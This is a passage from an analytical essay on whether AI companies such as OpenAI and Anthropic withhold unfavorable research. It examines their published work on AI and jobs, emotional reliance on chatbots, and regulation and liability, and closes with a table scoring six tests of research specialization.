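One of them was Tom Cunningham, who left in September. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) reports that in his parting message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Anonymous sources suggested to WIRED that the company preferred positive findings, such as an estimate that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

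Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal Slack message after Cunningham left. He wrote that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that people expect it to "take agency for the outcomes" because it also puts AI into the world. This means OpenAI should build solutions as well as describe problems. OpenAI publicly denied suppressing research. A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Ronnie Chatterji as chief economist.

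The evidence for suppression is serious but limited. Cunningham wrote his message for colleagues rather than the press, which makes it easier to believe that he meant it. But readers can't tell what the unnamed sources saw, and neither eWeek nor Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* identifies a study that OpenAI blocked. The many articles about the dispute repeat WIRED's reporting, so they count as one piece of evidence.

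The team's reporting line is a separate concern. Gizmodo notes that Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, who has a reputation for damage control. An executive who looks after OpenAI's public standing therefore oversees economists whose findings could hurt it. This creates a conflict of interest even if Lehane has never asked anyone to change a paper.

Kwon's principle could also delay bad news without anyone intending to hide it. If OpenAI waits until it has a solution to job losses, governments and economists lose time they could have spent on their own solutions. Comparative advantage implies instead that a company that thinks outsiders are better at designing unemployment insurance should tell them about a problem as early as it can.

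### What OpenAI has published on jobs since then

In February 2026 the Indian think tank ICRIER released an OpenAI-supported survey of 650 Indian IT firms. It found no mass layoffs and a modest slowdown in hiring, mostly at entry level, according to Business Standard's *AI boosts productivity, not triggering mass layoffs* (2026). The researchers said they couldn't attribute the slowdown to AI alone.

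OpenAI's main study came out in April. Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, sorted 921 American occupations into four categories by asking three questions:

1. **Exposure:** could AI help with a large share of the work?
2. **Human necessity:** does the job need a person for physical, legal or personal reasons?
3. **Demand elasticity:** if the work became cheaper, how much more of it would customers buy?

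Richmond then compared the categories with data on consumers' use of ChatGPT for work and with official unemployment figures.

| Category | Share of jobs | Task time AI could affect | Task time reflected in ChatGPT use | Unemployment, early 2024 | Unemployment, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| Will reorganize, perhaps with fewer workers | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
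| Could grow with AI | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% | 3.5% | 3.8% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% | 4.5% | 5.1% |

A company that wanted to hide every risk wouldn't publish these results. The first two categories cover 42% of the jobs in the study, or about 62 million. Richmond stresses that the categories aren't forecasts of job losses, and notes that unemployment rose most in the jobs least exposed to AI.

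The division between jobs at risk and jobs that could grow depends heavily on demand elasticity. Suppose AI lets each worker do 10% more, labor is the only cost, and the price falls by about 10%. If the elasticity is 0.4, customers buy 4% more, so employers need about 6% fewer workers. If it is 1.5, customers buy 15% more, and employers need about 5% more workers. At an elasticity of 1, the number of workers needed stays about the same.

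Richmond had one of OpenAI's own models estimate the elasticities, and acknowledges they are the least directly observed part of the framework. A modest error in them could move a job across the break-even point. The ChatGPT data don't help much here, because people use ChatGPT almost as much for the work of jobs that could grow (22.7%) as for the work of jobs at higher risk (23.8%).

OpenAI's public summary doesn't always match the method. *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) gives software development as an example of a job that will reorganize, but Richmond places demand for developers' work among the most elastic, which should point toward growth.

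OpenAI also presented the study reassuringly. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026), which had the story first, emphasized that the most exposed workers might not be the first hit by job losses. OpenAI filed its summary under "Global Affairs", along with a September report, *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026). Its Global Affairs newsletter, *AI at Work, Spring 2026* (2026), reported that workers in high-risk jobs are no more worried about losing their jobs than most other workers. Even if this is true, workers' worries are a poor measure of their risk.

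Framing also matters in OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026), which analyzed more than 800,000 messages from American ChatGPT users and estimated that 16.8% of work messages concern tasks associated with another occupation. OpenAI gives the example of a salesperson who explores customer data that might once have gone to an analyst. The salesperson's job has expanded, as the title says, but the employer may now need fewer analysts, and the messages alone can't show whether it does.

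### What Anthropic has published on jobs

Anthropic released its main study in March 2026. It measures exposure partly by how people use Claude, giving full weight to tasks Claude does by itself and half weight to tasks it assists with. Computer programmers are the most exposed, with 75% of their tasks covered.

Anthropic's economists compared the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with the 30% who had no measurable exposure. They found no systematic difference in how unemployment had changed in the two groups since late 2022. Their method could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so they could have missed a smaller one. A "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the most exposed group doubled from 3% to 6%, should have been visible.

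They also published the less welcome result that people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in exposed occupations at a rate averaging 14% lower than in 2022, while people over 25 saw no such fall. The result is only just statistically significant, and some of the young people may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to school. This kind of harm can be missing from unemployment figures, because many people looking for their first job have no previous occupation for researchers to classify. The unemployment figures in OpenAI's study have the same gap, and Richmond doesn't break them down by age.

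Anthropic's economists have also contradicted its chief executive in public. In May 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, argued that AI had caused no material rise in unemployment and said he didn't expect one within a year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*). He noted, however, that hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI had softened. In *Where Is the AI Jobs Apocalypse?* (McCrory, 2026), he adds that AI doesn't systematically handle all the tasks of any job.

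This disagreement makes it hard to say which results are unfavorable to Anthropic. Evidence of job losses could lead to taxes or restrictions, but it would also support Amodei's warnings. Evidence of a healthy job market makes Anthropic's product look safer but makes Amodei look alarmist. A test that compares favorable and unfavorable publications works better for OpenAI, whose public message on jobs is more consistently optimistic.

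### Independent findings on jobs

Independent researchers have mostly reached similar conclusions. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in official data for summer 2026 compared with earlier summers, even after including people who wanted a job but weren't officially counted as unemployed. Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

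The job market shows signs of trouble for young people. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, and sees some evidence that AI has reduced demand for young white-collar workers. Anthropic's study cites research by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 6% to 16%. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) describes similar payroll research in which employment of more experienced workers stayed broadly stable.

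Freelancers may have felt the effects sooner. A study of hiring on a freelance marketplace, described in UCLA Anderson Review, found that demand in fields exposed to AI fell by 7%, and that workers' credentials, ratings and self-descriptions became about 7.8% less important in predicting who got the work. Ramp's *AI's first substitution* reports that the share of companies' spending going to freelance marketplaces fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in 2025, while the share going to AI providers rose from zero to nearly 3%. Ramp sells spending-management software, and the companies in its data may not be typical.

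In November 2026 OpenAI published its own research on freelancing, *Work at the Frontier*, with Upwork, a large freelance marketplace. The summary highlights shifting demand, new combinations of skills, and larger budgets and more hours for projects involving AI. These findings can hold even if fields exposed to AI are shrinking overall, because the people who win AI-related projects aren't necessarily those who lost other work.

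The clearest example of the benefit of shared data is a study from an investment firm. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) combined Anthropic's public usage data with wages and employment in 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It found no detectable effect on employment, but estimated that heavy exposure to AI had reduced real wage growth by 6.7%. It estimated the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. Something else that changed after 2023 might explain part of the result, and the usage data cover only Claude's users. Still, a company trying to hide AI's harms would have reason to prevent such a finding, and Anthropic's data made it possible.

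A company's choice of outcome can also miss some effects on workers. Anthropic reasonably chose unemployment because it captures people who want work and can't find it, but Financial Express' *Did Anthropic’s ‘AI Labour Market’ study fall short on measuring real economic impacts?* relays the criticism that unemployment is a blunt measure, which can overlook lower wages, slower promotions and fewer entry-level positions.

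### Two ways to read the evidence on jobs

A defender of OpenAI could say that its staff disagreed about the purpose of a company research team, and that Cunningham wanted more academic freedom than most companies offer. Since then, OpenAI has published a large estimate of jobs at risk, paid for outside studies and opened its Economic Research Exchange. Independent economists haven't found mass unemployment, which is what OpenAI would supposedly want to hide.

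A critic could reply that almost everything OpenAI publishes on jobs comes with reassurance, and that its economists still answer to an executive responsible for the company's image. The public also has no list of studies OpenAI started and dropped. Agreement with independent research shows that the published results are plausible, but it doesn't show that OpenAI published everything it found.

The charitable reading is stronger for jobs than for most topics, because outsiders can check the main result without the company's help. If OpenAI held back a paper on hiring, economists with payroll records could still find much of what it contained. They would have more trouble replacing a study of which tasks employers had moved from junior staff to ChatGPT.

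### The 2025 studies of emotional reliance

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies in March 2025, the last month in the count by Strauss and colleagues. OpenAI employees co-wrote both studies.

The first was a randomized trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025), in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or a free choice of topic).

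People who spoke with ChatGPT initially seemed less lonely and less dependent on it than those who typed, but these advantages shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to lower dependence, compared with conversations on topics people chose themselves. In every group, people who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more and socialize less with other people.

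That last result is the most worrying and the hardest to interpret. People chose how much to use ChatGPT, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the other way around. No group went without the chatbot, so the trial couldn't show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it. With about 327 people in each of the text and voice conditions, a simple comparison between two conditions would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. It would be more likely to miss smaller effects, which could matter a great deal for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

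The other study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang et al., 2025), used software to search more than three million conversations for emotional cues, such as signs of affection or distress, and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations, and very heavy users reported more signs of dependence. This is also a correlation, but it comes from people using ChatGPT for their own reasons.

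### Later figures on users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many users show signs of serious distress. The last column assumes 800 million weekly users, the figure OpenAI gave at the time.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
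| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, and that its estimates might change. If its software wrongly flagged one user in a thousand for emotional attachment, about 800,000 of the 1.2 million would be false alarms. But the software could also miss people, and a one-week figure leaves out those in distress at other times of the year.

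OpenAI published these numbers when it announced an improvement to its product. It said mental health experts had helped it reduce unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%, depending on the subject. This fits Kwon's idea that the company should offer solutions along with problems. It also means the public learned the scale of the problem when OpenAI also had good news to report, and outsiders can't tell how long the company had known.

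OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. By its own account, research on the subject hadn't been part of its process for releasing models earlier that year. So the company did more about emotional reliance after complaints and bad publicity, whereas under the test for changes in policy, a company avoiding the subject would be expected to do less.

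Anthropic also released figures in *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025). It reported that 2.9% of Claude conversations were emotional ones, such as requests for personal advice or counseling, and that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. These figures can't show whether Claude's users are less attached than ChatGPT's, because Anthropic counted conversations while OpenAI counted people, and a few users could be having most of the emotional conversations.

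### Could outsiders repeat this research?

A university could repeat the trial if it could afford to recruit and pay about a thousand people. It could build a similar chatbot through the API, as *When Chatbots Accommodate* did for 110 people, and improve on the trial's design by adding a group that doesn't use a chatbot. It couldn't reproduce everything about ChatGPT, but it could test the same basic claims.

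Outsiders can't repeat the analysis of platform use, because they would need a large sample of real conversations and a way to link them to people's survey answers. They also can't check OpenAI's figures on distress without the conversations or the error rates of the software that classified them.

OpenAI could reasonably defend its record on emotional reliance. It worked with academics, published findings that link heavy use to loneliness, and disclosed that an alarming number of users were in distress, though no law seems to have required the disclosure. Dependence is hard to define, and users would have good reason to object if companies freely shared conversations about suicide.

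On a critical reading, OpenAI has released just enough to show that the problem is large, but not enough for anyone to find out how far ChatGPT causes it. OpenAI could run an experiment on a less engaging version of the product, or publish the results of any it has already run. Gizmodo mentions a *New York Times* report that accused OpenAI of knowing about the mental health risks of addictive design and pursuing that design anyway. If that is right, the company knew about risks that the public didn't, which counts strongly against specialization as the explanation.

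Specialization is a weak explanation in either case, because the best evidence depends on OpenAI's own records and experiments. Privacy could still justify leaving some findings unpublished, but not error rates or the average result of an experiment.

### Regulation and liability

Outsiders seem best placed to study how governments should regulate AI and who should pay when it does harm. Laws, court decisions and companies' safety policies are mostly public, and lawyers can learn from how other dangerous products were regulated. AI companies also have a direct financial interest in the answers, which was one of Brundage's reasons for doing policy research outside the industry.

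Many outsiders have worked on the subject. They include Charnock and colleagues on what companies should disclose, GovAI on outside assessments, and the Knight First Amendment Institute on legal protection for researchers. None of them needed private chat records to develop their proposals.

But companies haven't left the subject to them. Richmond follows the job categories with policy advice, such as early-warning systems for workers at risk and changes to government purchasing for jobs that could grow. OpenAI's summary also suggests policies that "encourage adoption" of AI, which would bring the company more customers. Amodei has called for wage insurance and a universal basic income, according to Lichtenberg.

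Companies and their leaders also try to influence the law directly. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a major backer of Leading the Future, a political group that regards most AI safety regulation as an obstacle to innovation. According to eWeek, David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to bring about regulation that would suit it. Supporting strict rules can be as self-interested as opposing them, since a large company can often afford to comply more easily than a small rival.

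### What outsiders still need from companies

Legal researchers still need some private information, for example when they study liability. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. The formula is B < P × L, where B is the cost or burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

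Suppose a safeguard for teenagers would cost an AI company $2 million a year, and that without it there is a 30% chance each year of harm worth $10 million. The expected harm is $3 million, so a company that left the safeguard out would be negligent. If the chance is only 10%, the expected harm is $1 million, and the company wouldn't be. (This assumes that the safeguard works perfectly. If it prevented only half of the harm, it would be worth half as much.)

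Outsiders can often use court cases and medical costs to estimate the size of a loss. They know much less about how likely the loss is, because estimating that requires deployment logs, or about the drawbacks of a safeguard, which may include slower answers and lost customers. If a company claims that a rule would be ruinous, lawmakers can't easily check the claim.

The most useful information would therefore include:

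- records of incidents and near misses, with enough detail to show what went wrong
- test results with and without a safeguard
- estimates of what each safeguard costs
- descriptions of how the company uses its most capable models internally

Reports that go only to regulators, like California's on internal use, can help with enforcement. They help less with designing new rules, because the academics who propose such rules can't see the evidence.

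Outside lawyers could also design rules that require companies to measure harm, or that treat failing to measure it as negligence, so that companies can no longer limit their liability by not knowing about the harm. A company has little reason to propose such rules for itself, so it makes sense to leave this work to outsiders.

The evidence on regulation partly fits both a charitable and a critical view of the companies. On the charitable view, they contribute practical knowledge and state their interests openly, while legislatures and independent researchers decide how to use that knowledge. On the critical view, they join the debate whenever it affects their profits and withhold the facts that would let anyone test their claims. Companies show little sign of avoiding regulation as a topic, but they can still avoid particular questions within it, such as how cheaply they could have prevented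 a harm.

### Results of the six tests

The answers combine evidence on several companies, mainly OpenAI and Anthropic, and wouldn't necessarily be the same for each.

| Test | Jobs | Emotional reliance | Regulation and liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company lack an advantage in the topic? | Yes for employment and wages, no for how workers use AI | No for how common reliance is or what the product causes, yes for small trials | Yes, except on technical facts and costs |
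| Does it hand over the inputs? | Partly, through public figures and approved projects | Very little, and no users' histories | Partly. Evidence missing on the cost of safeguards |
| Does anyone outside take the topic up? | Yes, many economists | Yes, but mostly with small or unusual samples | Yes, many researchers |
| Does it publish favorable and unfavorable results alike? | It publishes both, but former staff dispute OpenAI's balance. Evidence missing on dropped studies | It publishes both, but too few to judge | Evidence missing, because most publications are proposals rather than results |
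| Does it study the question privately? | Evidence missing on how much OpenAI has left unpublished | OpenAI says it does research on this. Evidence missing on unpublished results | Evidence missing |
| Does its policy change when results turn bad? | Sources say OpenAI became more guarded. Evidence missing on when and why | OpenAI added safety tests after criticism. Evidence missing on canceled studies | Evidence missing |
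| Overall | Mostly fits specialization, with a credible complaint against OpenAI | Fits specialization poorly, but doesn't prove avoidance | Outsiders have the advantage, but companies haven't left the topic to them |
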